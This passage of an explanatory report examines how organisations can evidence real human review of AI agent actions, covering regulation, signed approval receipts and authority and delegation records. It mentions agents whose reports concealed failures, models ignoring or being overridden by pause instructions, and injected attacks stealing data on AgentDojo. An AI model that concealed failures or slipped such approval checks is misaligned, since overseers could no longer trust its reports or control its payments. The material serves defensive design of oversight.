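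The ICO is firmest on timing, saying that organisations *must* ensure that human involvement comes before they apply the decision to the person, while they can still change it. A recruiter who receives a list of rejections after the emails have gone out would not meet this requirement. Reviewing the list earlier does not guarantee that a refusal works, since an email system might still send a rejection that the recruiter had refused.

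The draft covers records in one sentence, which states that organisations "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". The ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice, so this wording is weaker than the wording on timing. It is still useful, because a record of *how* somebody was involved has to contain more than the fact that they were. The chapter does not list what to store, so a company may not know whether it needs the recruiter's notes, a copy of the screen, the time spent on each applicant or all of these.

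In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. The call has no binding force (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the answers will inform the statutory code. It contains 30 requests for evidence (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). One concerns logs that identify the agent alongside its actions and reveal any tampering. Others concern audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data, and how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages.

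In a multi-stage decision, the stage a person reviews may not be the one that settles the outcome. An agent might reduce 900 applications to 30 and show the recruiter only those. Even if the recruiter assesses all 30 carefully, no human has reviewed the other 870 applications, and excellent approval records for the 30 might not reveal this.

### Recruiters who did not know the machine was deciding

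The ICO found evidence of this kind of mistake when it spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's main finding from March 2026, that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The employers often did not realise this, so they did not appreciate which safeguards they owed applicants.

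Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the country, and the ICO wrote "likely" because it was giving a judgement about their processes. The finding still casts doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites a survey in which 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The figure was 10 per cent among large businesses. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and it takes the low figures as a sign that people remain involved.

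That inference depends on whether the labels are accurate. In another survey cited in the assessment, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiter makes the decisions would give the same answers as one whose recruiter does, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at what the recruiters see and do.

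### California's three-part definition

California's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Technology "substantially replaces" a human decision when a business uses it without human involvement. Under the regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer to:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
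- review and analyse that output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any part is missing from a significant decision, the business must assess the risks, notify people beforehand, and give them rights of access and a way to opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

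The first part concerns competence, the second information and the third authority. The regulator deliberately left time out of the definition. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains the regulator's replies to public comments, one group of commenters warned that businesses would provide the bare minimum of human involvement. They wanted the regulations to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time" and a description of the technology's logic from its developer.

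The agency declined, replying that reviewers must already analyse the output, which includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. So a recruiter with four seconds per applicant should fail the test, because nobody can analyse a job application in that time. But a business that reads only the three-part definition could miss this requirement, and the regulator would have to prove that the analysis did not take place.

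Other commenters proposed a looser rule, under which a business would need only a reviewer equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, who would not have to review each result. The agency rejected this too, but confirmed that reviewers do not have to examine "all" information.

### What the rules cover and what they leave unproved

Taken together, the rules touch on all five conditions, but none of them covers every one.

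| Condition | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the option | Training in the ICO draft; knowing how to use the output in California | Whether the reviewer knew that they could refuse |
| Authority | Article 26 of the AI Act; the EU data protection test; the ICO draft; California | Whether the authority covered this particular decision |
| Time and information | Relevant data in the ICO draft; relevant information and, by the agency's reading, time in California | How much time is enough |
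| Refusal would have stopped the action | Powers to disregard, reverse and stop in Article 14; review before the decision takes effect in the ICO draft | Whether a refusal worked in practice |
| Cost not prohibitive | The 2019 post described by Data Protection Report | Whether reviewers now have any such protection |

Most of these provisions describe what a reviewer must be able to do, while the logging provisions mainly cover what the system did. A company could therefore follow both sets of rules and still be unable to show how a particular decision was reviewed. Its logs might contain every score that the recruitment agent produced, and a separate policy might give recruiters full authority to overturn a score. Neither would show whether the recruiter who rejected a particular applicant saw the CV, had time to read it or could have held back the email.

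Draft technical standards for logging address parts of this problem, but the laws themselves leave most of the choice to the company.

### The case for flexible wording

Regulators have reasons for leaving the choice open. The California Privacy Protection Agency calls its definition a "performance-based standard" and says it must work across many industries and factual situations. A fixed list of fields that suits a bank reviewing loans might be useless to a school awarding places. Lists also become outdated, and companies can treat them as forms to fill in. For example, a recruiter who must record a reason for each rejection may soon paste the same sentence into every record.

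Detailed duties would also burden organisations that pose little risk. Commenters in California mentioned businesses with few staff, and one worried that the rules would cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The agency answered that its requirements apply only where a business uses such tools to make a significant decision about a consumer. The ICO has promised proportionate guidance that avoids "undue burdens". It cites a survey in which 34 per cent of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI.

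These are good arguments against a universal list of log fields, but they are less persuasive for decisions the law already classifies as significant, because that classification excludes low-risk uses. Vague duties can also cause problems. The ICO cites another survey in which 37 per cent of UK business leaders had no plans to adopt AI, largely because the regulation was unclear. A company that doesn't know what evidence a regulator will accept may store far too much, including applicants' personal data and minute-by-minute monitoring of its own recruiters, or it may store only the approval click.

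A regulator could keep the flexible test and still require evidence for each part of it. The company would choose the format, but it would have to show, for any rejected applicant, what the recruiter saw, what authority they had and that the rejection had not yet gone out when they reviewed it. An employer with ten applicants could do this with a saved copy of each application and a dated note. An employer that rejects thousands of people a week would need software to capture the same facts, which it could build into the system that sends the rejection emails.

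## What the approver was shown

When a log entry records that someone "reviewed" a payment, it can stand for any of four facts:

- the information existed somewhere in the company's systems;
- the software displayed it to the approver;
- the approver read it;
- the approver understood it.

With the $48,000 payment, the supplier's old account number may have been in the supplier file but not on the approval screen. It may have been on the screen, below the part the approver looked at. Or the approver may have read both numbers and assumed the supplier had changed branches.

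A company can fairly easily show that information existed. A supplier file with a dated history can prove that somebody entered the new account on Tuesday, two days before the approval. To show that the software displayed it, the company needs a record made at the time, such as a copy of the screen, or the data and template version used to produce it. The forum discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* opens with a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show what confidence score the clinician saw or which version of the model produced it.

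Software can provide only indirect evidence that an approver read a document. It can log that they opened an attachment, scrolled to the end and kept the page open for two minutes, but they may have been doing something else during that time. Logs are better evidence that a document was not read, because nobody can read a forty-page contract in six seconds. If the approver has to type the last four digits of the new account number, the entry shows that they found the number, but not that they compared it with the old one.

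No log can prove that an approver understood a request, because a log records events and understanding is an ability. An approver who understands the request could explain why a changed account is suspicious, and would know that calling the telephone number in the supplier's email doesn't show that the request is genuine. Any event that a company logs as a sign of understanding can occur without it, since people can paste in the reason they gave last time or guess the right answer. The log may also show only a click from someone who fully understands the risk.

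One way to get better evidence is to ask approvers at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An approver who answers "that the new account belongs to the supplier" is probably considering the right question. Such an answer becomes weaker evidence once people learn which answers the software accepts.

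An approver may also know things that were never on the screen, such as something a colleague told them. A record of the display therefore shows what the company presented to the approver, not everything they knew.

### Binding the display to the action

A saved screenshot is the simplest proof of display, but someone can edit it later, and nothing in it links the image to the payment the bank received. A presentation binding is a cryptographic link between an approval and the exact text or screen content that the software prepared for the approver. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes one way to create this link, using a $2.4 million wire transfer as an example.

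The process starts with an *action object*, a short structured file that holds the action's arguments. For the wire transfer, it records the type of action, the treasury system, the transfer's number in that system, the amount, the currency and the receiving account. It also records the requesting agent, the version of the company policy that applies and the time of the request, 17:21:04 on 9 June 2026.

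Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order or with different spacing. The software therefore puts the object into a *canonical form*, which is one agreed way of writing it. It then computes a hash of the result with SHA-256, a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that match it. If a thief changes one digit of the account, the fingerprint changes. The hash is computed from the characters rather than their meaning, so "2400000" and "2400000.00" also give different fingerprints. A mismatch proves that the data differ but does not by itself prove fraud.

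Each approver signs an *authorization context* that the approval service assembles for them. It contains the action hash, a hash of the exact policy, the identifiers of the agent and the approver, and the system meant to act on the approval. It also includes random values that help stop anyone from using the approval twice. The policy in the example requires two approvals, so two people sign separate contexts for the same wire.

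The operator of the approval service does not hold the approver's private key. Schrock recommends keeping it on the approver's own device or on a hardware security key, which requires a fingerprint or PIN before signing. The operator can delay or lose a request but cannot forge the signature. Refusals are also signed. Schrock also describes older systems in which the operator signs on the approver's behalf, and advises treating those signatures as the operator's assertion.

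Each context has an expiry time. The one in the example runs from 17:21:05 to 17:36:05. The approver signs at 17:24:40 and the service records the approval as used at 17:25:02, both within the fifteen minutes. Without a limit, an agent could hold an approval for a week and use it after the supplier had reported a fraud.

So far the signature covers the action but not the screen. An optional *display hash*, a fingerprint of the content prepared for display, fills that gap. It sits inside the context, so the approver's signature covers it too:

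action hash = SHA-256(canonical action object)

display hash = SHA-256(content prepared for display)

context hash = SHA-256(canonical context, which contains both hashes)

signature = signature over the context hash, made with the approver's key

Schrock allows several kinds of display evidence. In one, the auditor regenerates the display text from the action object by fixed rules, hashes it and compares the hash with the one the approver signed. The auditor also checks a separate signature from the approval software, using a key obtained independently of the company that presents the receipt. The check fails if the display evidence is missing, does not match or comes from software the auditor has no reason to trust.

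The changed bank account would be hard to catch under this scheme. In Schrock's example, the action object contains only a hash of the receiving account, which keeps the number out of the receipt. A screen generated from that object alone would show the approver a string of meaningless characters. To help the approver catch a thief, the approval software has to fetch the account number itself, confirm that it produces the same hash, and display it.

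### What a valid receipt leaves unproved

Schrock acknowledges that a valid receipt shows only that a key registered under an approver's identifier signed the context. It does not identify the person behind the key, so whoever keeps the register has to vouch for them. The receipt also does not establish that the approver understood the action, that the action was lawful or safe, or that it ran. Someone checking a receipt offline can't tell whether the company has since revoked the key.

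Schrock ranks the *presentation attack*, in which the approver signs for one action while believing it to be another, as the greatest danger. A display hash reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because the hash covers the content that the software prepared, and a compromised device could still display something else. For high-value payments, Schrock therefore requires the company to register its display templates along with the policy, so that the signature also covers the screen layout. Above a threshold that the company sets, the amount and the recipient must also appear on a second screen that the operator of the approval service did not produce. For instance, the system that will make the payment might send them directly to the approver's device.

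The recorded time of an approval also needs outside evidence. In a revision of 16 August 2026, Schrock adds that someone who steals a key can sign a new approval and backdate it, and that an offline check cannot distinguish it from an old one. Only an independent record of the order of events, such as an external timestamp, can show whether the approval was signed before the theft. Without one, the verifier has to report the result as indeterminate.

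The proposal at first overstated what such evidence could prove. In the June version, Schrock required the approver to see a faithful rendering of the action but included no display hash, so nobody could check afterwards what the approver had seen. Arun Thallapelly, who designed a related format, pointed this out, and Schrock added the binding and narrowed the claims. Schrock had also promised proof that an authorised human approved the action "exactly once". The August version limits this claim to systems that share one record of used approvals.

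This is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has not been adopted as a standard. Schrock submitted it as an individual, on behalf of EMILIA Protocol, Inc., a company that promotes the protocol, and no group within the task force has taken it up. Outsiders have done little testing. One separately written program passed 164 test cases in July, but those cases predate the current version, and the newest part has only one reference program, written by the protocol's own developers. The underlying hashing and signing techniques are much older and better tested, and a company can use them without this format.

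### What belongs on the screen

Presentation binding works equally well for useful and useless screens. A flawless receipt for the $48,000 payment might prove only that the approver saw a screen with no account number on it.

The approver should see the exact action arguments, above all the full account number. A summary written by the agent is a poor substitute because it describes what the agent reports it will do. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures. But raw arguments can be unreadable, especially when the action is a long database change. A sensible compromise is to show text that ordinary software generates from the arguments by fixed rules. An auditor can regenerate this text.

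Differences from the last similar request are often more informative than the request itself. If fourteen payments went to one account and the fifteenth goes to another, that change should stand out. In a batch of sixty invoices, the screen can hide the fifty-nine that go to familiar accounts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend showing a completed batch of agent work as a list of changes. The record should state which baseline the screen used for comparison, because a poor choice can mislead the approver. Suppose a thief first obtained a $40 payment to a new account, then requested $48,000. "No change since the last payment" would be true of the second request but badly misleading. Comparing the account with the last one that somebody verified by telephone would reveal the change.

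A statement of uncertainty is most useful to the approver when it concerns a particular fact. "Nobody has confirmed this account with the supplier" gives the approver something to check, whereas "confidence: 92 per cent" does not. Schrock's format has an optional field for the agent's reason for asking a human, such as uncertainty, novelty, or the action's size or irreversibility, and the agent can add a note of up to 280 characters. The approver's signature covers this statement, which proves that it was part of the request but not that it was true. The approval software must label it as an unverified claim.

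The screen should also show evidence against the action. For example, the email announcing the new account may have come from an address that differs by one letter from the supplier's usual one, or the new bank may be in a country where the supplier has no business. An agent assigned to pay invoices may not look for such facts, so the company may need a separate check that does.

Mitchell and her co-authors cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the system's decision, which also gives auditors a record. For the payment, the screen could show the two account numbers and the odd email address, ask for the approver's view, and only then show that the agent recommends paying.

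Somebody can manipulate the text that an approver reads, so at least one important fact should come from a source other than the agent, such as the bank's check of the name on the account or a note from the colleague who telephoned the supplier. Two lines on a screen that both derive from the same forged email count as one source. Schrock's second screen confirms where the money will go, but not whether that account belongs to the supplier.

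The approver has to divide their attention among all these additions. Mitchell et al. say that agents already produce more material than people can review, and warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase unjustified trust. A company could display the few facts that might change the decision and put the rest behind a link. The record then has to distinguish the two, because an approver who didn't open the link never saw the material behind it, even though it was available.

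### A merger approved without the papers

Courts have judged approvals by the information the approvers had. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Horsey, 1985), the best-known American example, the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company without informing themselves.

Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railway-car leasing company Trans Union, proposed selling it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, or about $690 million, when the shares traded at around $38. He called a board meeting for Saturday, 20 September 1980, with a day's notice and without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary and nothing to support the price, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening,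 though neither he nor any other director had read it.

The outside directors were four chief executives and a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school, and they knew Trans Union's finances well. A record of their competence and authority would have looked excellent.

The directors never saw much of the existing information they needed. Van Gorkom had suggested the $55 price himself, based on what a buyer could finance with borrowed money rather than on what the company was worth. The finance chief, Donald Romans, had prepared a study with a range of $55 to $65, and at a meeting an hour before the board met, he had objected that the price was too low. He told the board that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range. No director asked him why or asked to see the study.

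Delaware law presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, and whoever challenges them must show otherwise. The test is whether they considered all the material information "reasonably available to them", and they are liable only for gross negligence. A perfect copy of the screen can therefore still be insufficient as an approval record. If the supplier's real telephone number was one click away and the approver never looked, an investigator needs to know that it was there.

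The directors argued that they were entitled to rely on Van Gorkom's account because the law lets directors rely on officers' reports. The court answered that such reliance must be in good faith and "not blind". Van Gorkom had not read the agreement he was describing, and a few questions would have revealed that his account had little basis. An approver who depends on an agent's summary is in a similar position if the screen doesn't show where the summary came from.

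The board also pointed to what it learned over the following four months. The lower court had accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court refused to judge the September decision by later knowledge. It considered separately whether the board's later steps had repaired the first mistake, and found that they had not. By the same reasoning, calling the supplier the day after the payment cannot make the approval informed, although it may help recover the money.

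One of those later steps shows why the exact text matters. On 8 October, the directors approved amendments to the agreement that they had not seen. Pritzker's side did not produce the written amendments until 10 October, and they differed considerably from Van Gorkom's description and seriously constrained Trans Union's ability to find a better deal. A system that required a hash of the approved text could not have recorded the 8 October approval, because no written amendments had been produced.

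In 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery again considered the approval of an unfinished document, in a case about Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Activision's board had approved a draft that lacked the amount shareholders would receive and a disclosure letter that the draft mentioned 45 times, as Morris James (2024) reports. The court held that a board must approve at least an "essentially complete" agreement. It reasoned, in a passage JD Supra quotes, that approval would serve little purpose if somebody could change the essential terms afterwards. The court ruled at an early stage, on a motion to dismiss, and by April 2024 a committee of the state bar had approved a proposal to change the statute, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Activision Merger Approval Process Violated DGCL* (2024).

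*Van Gorkom* is a poor guide to who would have to pay damages today. Commentary in Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for a lack of care. The legislature responded by letting companies exempt their directors from such damages, and the commentary considers liability on the same facts unlikely now. The case also concerns the sale of a company, where directors owe duties that a clerk approving invoices does not. The court's method is still useful for examining other approvals. The court established what information the directors had when they made the decision and what more they could have had by asking.

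### Privacy and secrecy

Storing everything that approvers see is risky. The screens may contain bank details, job applicants' histories or the terms of an unannounced merger, which would make an archive of them attractive to thieves. Schrock warns that an agent's free-text notes can put details about other companies, internal findings and fragments of prompts into receipts meant to be kept for years and shared between organisations. Approvers face risks too. Mitchell and her co-authors call monitoring reviewers a form of workplace surveillance, and note that employers can reuse the data to judge performance.

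The company can address much of this by keeping the full display in a restricted archive and putting only its hash in the widely shared record. In a dispute, an authorised auditor obtains the archived copy, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the record. Most people who handle the record never see the bank details, and the company cannot replace the archived copy with a more favourable one without being detected. Schrock recommends recording the agent's reasons as a category and the number of the rule that applied, rather than as free text.

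Hashing hides information only if outsiders cannot guess it. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them all and find the one that matches. The usual remedy is a *salt*, a random value that the software adds before hashing and keeps secret. Schrock's format permits salted hashes for sensitive values. The display hash may also need a salt, because somebody who knows everything on the screen except those eight digits could otherwise find them by trying every combination.

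A single hash of the whole screen also makes partial disclosure difficult. If the company blacks out the supplier's prices before giving the copy to an outside auditor, the copy no longer matches the hash. With a separate salted hash for each field, the auditor can check the account number without seeing the prices.

The company has to keep the content of the archived screens for as long as a dispute is likely, because that content cannot be recovered from a hash. If the company deletes the screens after ninety days and the supplier complains after a hundred, the hash can only verify a copy that someone else kept. For job applicants, keeping the content that long may conflict with a promise to delete their data early. The company can reduce this conflict by storing less. To judge whether an approver could have spotted the changed account, an auditor needs both account numbers, the warnings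 on the screen and the source of each, but not a video of the whole session.

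## What authority the approver held

An approver who saw both account numbers on the $48,000 payment may still have had no right to approve it. When a company says that the right person decided, it is making four claims: that it knows who clicked (identity), that this person could judge the request (competence), that the company let them decide it (authority), and that the payment system would act on their decision (technical power). Any one of these can hold without the others:

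- *Identity.* A temp logs in with a passkey on their first morning and approves a request that reached them by mistake. The company knows exactly who clicked. But the temp can't tell an ordinary change of bank from a suspicious one and has no authority over payments, and the payment system ignores the click.
- *Competence.* Somebody using a login that six clerks share adds a comment that the new account is in a country where the supplier has no office. The writer plainly understood the problem. Nobody can tell which clerk it was, none of the six may decide on a payment, and the payment system does not process comments.
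- *Authority.* Company policy lets the duty treasurer approve payments up to $100,000. The log names only the post, and the company has lost that week's rota. Stand-ins receive no training, and nobody has set up the role in the payment system.
- *Technical power.* An old administrator account can still release any payment, and its password is in a shared document. An intern uses it to release the $48,000, thinking it belongs to a test system. The log shows only "admin".

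### Confirmation and grant

Many agents pause before a risky step and ask for confirmation in their own chat window. If the user clicks "yes", the agent carries on and logs the click. Sometimes the pause depends only on an instruction to the AI model, such as "always ask before paying". Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that the model can ignore such an instruction or an attacker's text can override it, so it is no substitute for a check by separate software.

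Even when the pause for approval works, the approver's click does not change what the agent is permitted to do. If the agent could already make payments, it could have made this payment without the click. The payment system receives the agent's instruction and cannot check whether anyone confirmed it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) by engineers from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It requires agents to tie any confirmation given in their interface to a grant from an authorization server, a separate system that decides what software may access. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it in September 2026 with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. That version states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute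 authorization" (quoted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao, 2026).

The draft builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. When a person delegates access to an agent, the authorization server issues the grant as follows:

1. The agent requests access and sends the person's browser to the authorization server.
2. The person logs in to that server, preferably with a passkey, and explicitly approves the access.
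3. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent presents the token to the payment service, which checks it and applies its own rules before paying.

The token identifies the agent, the person, the intended service and the scope of the permission. The agent never handles the person's password, and the authorization server has its own record of the approval. To confirm an action mid-task, the server can send a request to the person's phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for these requests is poorly suited to mid-task confirmations and may need more work.

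A grant alone does not prove that a person approved the payment. OAuth lets an agent obtain a grant on its own behalf, with nobody logging in. An ordinary access token may also cover many transactions, so a person who approved "access to payments" in March may not have known about the $48,000 payment. Kasselman and colleagues describe a narrower *transaction token*, which is tied to one transaction and does not work if the amount changes. The bank payment example in *AI-GRACE* (2026) ties the approval to the account, payee, amount, currency and execution date, and requires a new approval if any of them changes. Zhao constructs a case in which an email has a logged confirmation but no matching grant.

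Even a narrow grant depends on the server's configuration. If the server lets any employee approve payments, a junior clerk can produce a valid grant that the company never meant them to give. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Restricting the answer does not establish that the source was entitled to give it. An auditor therefore has to compare the grant with the company's rules on who may approve what.

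The working group's draft leaves those rules to each company, and it is unfinished and creates no legal duties. Signed receipts do not supply those rules either, since Schrock describes them as evidence that an authorization server may check before it issues a grant.

### The approver's authority at the moment of decision

If an accounts supervisor approved a $48,000 payment at 14:32 on a Monday in May, an auditor testing that approval later needs to know what authority the supervisor held at that time. A staff directory shows only current roles.

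| Item to record | Example entry | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Accounts supervisor since 1 March | The approver had already changed jobs |
| Limit | $50,000 to verified accounts, $10,000 to new ones | The limit did not cover this kind of payment |
| Policy version | Payments policy, version 12, with its hash | The company had tightened the rules a week earlier |
| Validity | 1 March to 31 December | Temporary cover had ended on the Friday |
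| Delegation | From the finance director, with no right to pass it on | The director never held the power they delegated |
| Revocation | None at 14:32, according to the live register | The director had withdrawn the delegation at noon |

This supervisor had no authority to approve the payment, because the money was going to a new account. A record that gave only the $50,000 limit would have made the approval look valid.

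In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) similarly counts a recorded approval as evidence only if somebody can separately verify the approver's identity, role, scope of authority, period of validity, delegation and policy version. Brömme did not test this conceptual model on a real system. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), executives of a company that sells authority records, give a comparable list in *Provable Authority*. They note that a finance director's login can be genuine even after the company has changed what the director may approve. By contrast, the minimum audit fields in Kasselman and colleagues' July draft include the agent, the person it acts for, the action requested and the decision, but not the policy version or the person's role or spending limit.

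Companies revise policies without renaming them, so a policy's name alone does not identify its version. Schrock's format hashes the policy text, so an approval given under one version cannot satisfy a requirement under another.

Authority can also lapse between the approval and the payment. For example, the director might withdraw the supervisor's delegation at 15:00, when the payment is due at 17:00. Some companies would let the approval stand because it was valid when given. In the *AI-GRACE* example, the payment service checks the approval record and the current policy again just before it pays. The company has to decide in advance which rule applies, and the record should show whether the approver held authority both at approval and at payment.

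Revoking an agent's permission grant does not cancel a payment request the agent has already sent. Zhou and Zhang consider a request that times out, leaving it unclear whether the purchase went through. Revoking the grant prevents a second attempt but does not show whether the first succeeded. They recommend recording which version of the grant authorised the request and marking the outcome as unknown until the service confirms what happened.

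### Separation of duties and joint approval

Someone who can both request and approve a payment can steal without help. Separation of duties prevents this by giving the two steps to different people. Under Schrock's format, whoever initiates an action must not approve it. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a similar rule for documents that AI agents rely on, under which even a senior reviewer cannot approve a version they wrote. The software applies the rule when it changes the document's status, so users cannot avoid it by bypassing the normal screen.

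Agents make it easier to evade the rule against approving one's own request. If an employee tells an agent to pay an invoice and then approves the agent's request, the log shows the agent as initiator and the employee as approver. A program that compares the two names finds no conflict, although the same person initiated and approved the payment. The record should therefore name the person whose instruction started the task, and the software should compare that name with the approver's. The record should also name whoever entered any new bank details for the supplier, because that person could direct the payment to themselves without requesting it.

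Separation can also apply between agents. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can issue grants to agents it creates but never to itself. Developers can also have one agent build a program and a different agent run it.

Companies often require two approvals for large payments. Suppose each approver misses a fraudulent change of account one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in twenty-five (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second approver follows the first, both still miss it one time in five. The record should show whether the second person could see the first decision and whether either reports to the other.

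A record of joint approval also has to rule out one person using two accounts and signatures collected on different occasions. Schrock's current format addresses the timing problem by putting the same fresh random value in every statement signed for one attempt. Nobody can then combine one manager's signature from Monday with another's from Thursday and present them as a joint approval.

### From a person to an agent, and on to another agent

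*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service dealing with an agent should be able to verify that the agent is an AI, which person it acts for and what that person has permitted. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a fully capable physician. The agent can't process video, so it makes a diagnosis without watching a specialist's recorded assessment. Nobody notices its note that it had not used all the information.

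One proposal uses three linked digital tokens. The first identifies the person and the second identifies the agent. The person signs the third, the *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and can include limits on the agent's authority, an expiry time and where to check whether the token has been revoked.

Their proposal also has a legal purpose. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a person or company can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent was authorised. The doctrine comes from cases about human agents, and South and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to AI. If it does, a company could be bound by a deal even if it can prove from its own records that nobody had authority to make it. A verifiable delegation would let the other party check the agent's authority before agreeing.

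Delegation is harder to trace when an agent delegates to another agent. Suppose the finance director lets a payables agent pay up to $50,000 a day, only to verified supplier accounts, and that agent has a second agent make the payments. The authority can grow at several points without anyone deciding to extend it.

The limits of an instruction can first be lost when the token is issued. If software reduces the director's instruction to the permission "make payments", the payment service can check the token correctly and still pay an unverified account. Zhou and Zhang describe the same loss with email, where permission to send one summary to one recipient becomes general permission to send mail.

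Authority can also grow at the handover. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that in some OAuth exchanges, software can request and receive more authority than an intermediary in the chain held. For example, the payment agent might be able to edit the supplier file even though the payables agent never could.

Copying a limit has a similar effect. If the payables agent starts two payment agents and gives each a limit of $50,000 a day, together they can spend $100,000 a day while each stays within its own limit. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the total before it pays. The software has to check that the amount is available and reserve it in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last $10,000.

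Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that may edit suppliers' bank details and pay existing suppliers can in effect pay anyone. Muruaga calls for rules that forbid such combinations and take account of what the agent has already done.

Finally, the record can fail to name the person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a sub-agent whose credential identifies the software environment but not the user. The log might read "payment agent, approved by payables agent", even though no human made a decision. An OAuth token can name the person and the agent in separate fields, but *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no production-ready standard lets every service in a longer chain trace the authority back to the person.

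The usual safeguard is to let authority only shrink as it passes along the chain. Muruaga expresses this as a rule that the infrastructure applies at every handover:

authority of the new agent = authority of the delegating agent ∩ authority its own role allows

The symbol ∩ means that the new agent receives only the permissions that appear in both sets. If the payables agent may read invoices and make payments, and the new agent's role allows making payments and editing supplier files, the new agent may only make payments. Prohibitions accumulate, so no agent can remove one it inherited.

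*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that rejects any delegation that would widen authority and checks every link in the delegation chain for revocation. A grant can also limit how many times authority may be passed on. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a value of 0 forbids further delegation and 1 allows it once. But companies often describe permissions in different terms, and software cannot tell whether "settle invoices" is narrower than "write to ledger" unless someone has defined how the two relate.

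Muruaga tested his system by inserting malicious actions into agents' work, to simulate agents that attackers had taken over. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for tool-using agents, the rate of successful data theft fell from 75–100 per cent to zero. The agents' usefulness on legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The system does not check individual action arguments, so a chain in which authority shrinks at every step could still send $48,000 to the wrong account.

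South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate its limits precisely, for example as read-only access to two columns of a data set, and that the user or the first agent approve the restatement. The record should show which of them approved it, because if the first agent did, no person has checked it. South and colleagues also warn that a user may miss a mistake when software translates plain language into formal permissions.

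### Authority to approve and authority to refuse

Companies usually define authority as a power to approve, as in "may approve payments up to $50,000". This leaves open what happens if the approver refuses.

Suppose a company's quality manager is supposed to sign off on a product launch, but her director can sign instead if she declines. She has authority to approve the launch but not to stop it. The security officer may be able to stop the launch but not order it, and the head of customer support may only have the right to object before the director decides.

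Joint approval can also separate the two powers. If *m* of *n* people must approve an action, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals to block it. When two managers must both approve, either can block the action. When any one of ten clerks can approve a payment, the payment is blocked only if all ten refuse, so a clerk who notices the false account cannot stop it by refusing if a colleague is willing to approve it.

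| What the person could do | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| Approve or refuse | The rule that gave them both powers, and that nobody else could approve after they refused |
| Approve but not halt | Who could have approved instead, and who had authority to halt the action |
| Halt but not approve | The rule that gave them the veto, and who gave the actual approval |
| Object only | The objection and its time, who overruled it and on what authority, and whether that person had received it before deciding |

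Many logs keep only approvals. Brömme would require them to record rejections too, and would include dissenting views in the record of a group decision. Otherwise, two approvals out of three look the same whether the third manager was on holiday or refused because of the changed account.

A manager may object to a launch but sign the approval because her director tells her to. If the company keeps only her signature, she appears to have supported the launch. The approval form could let her record that she signed on instruction, name the director and attach her objection.

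## What alternatives and escalation paths were open

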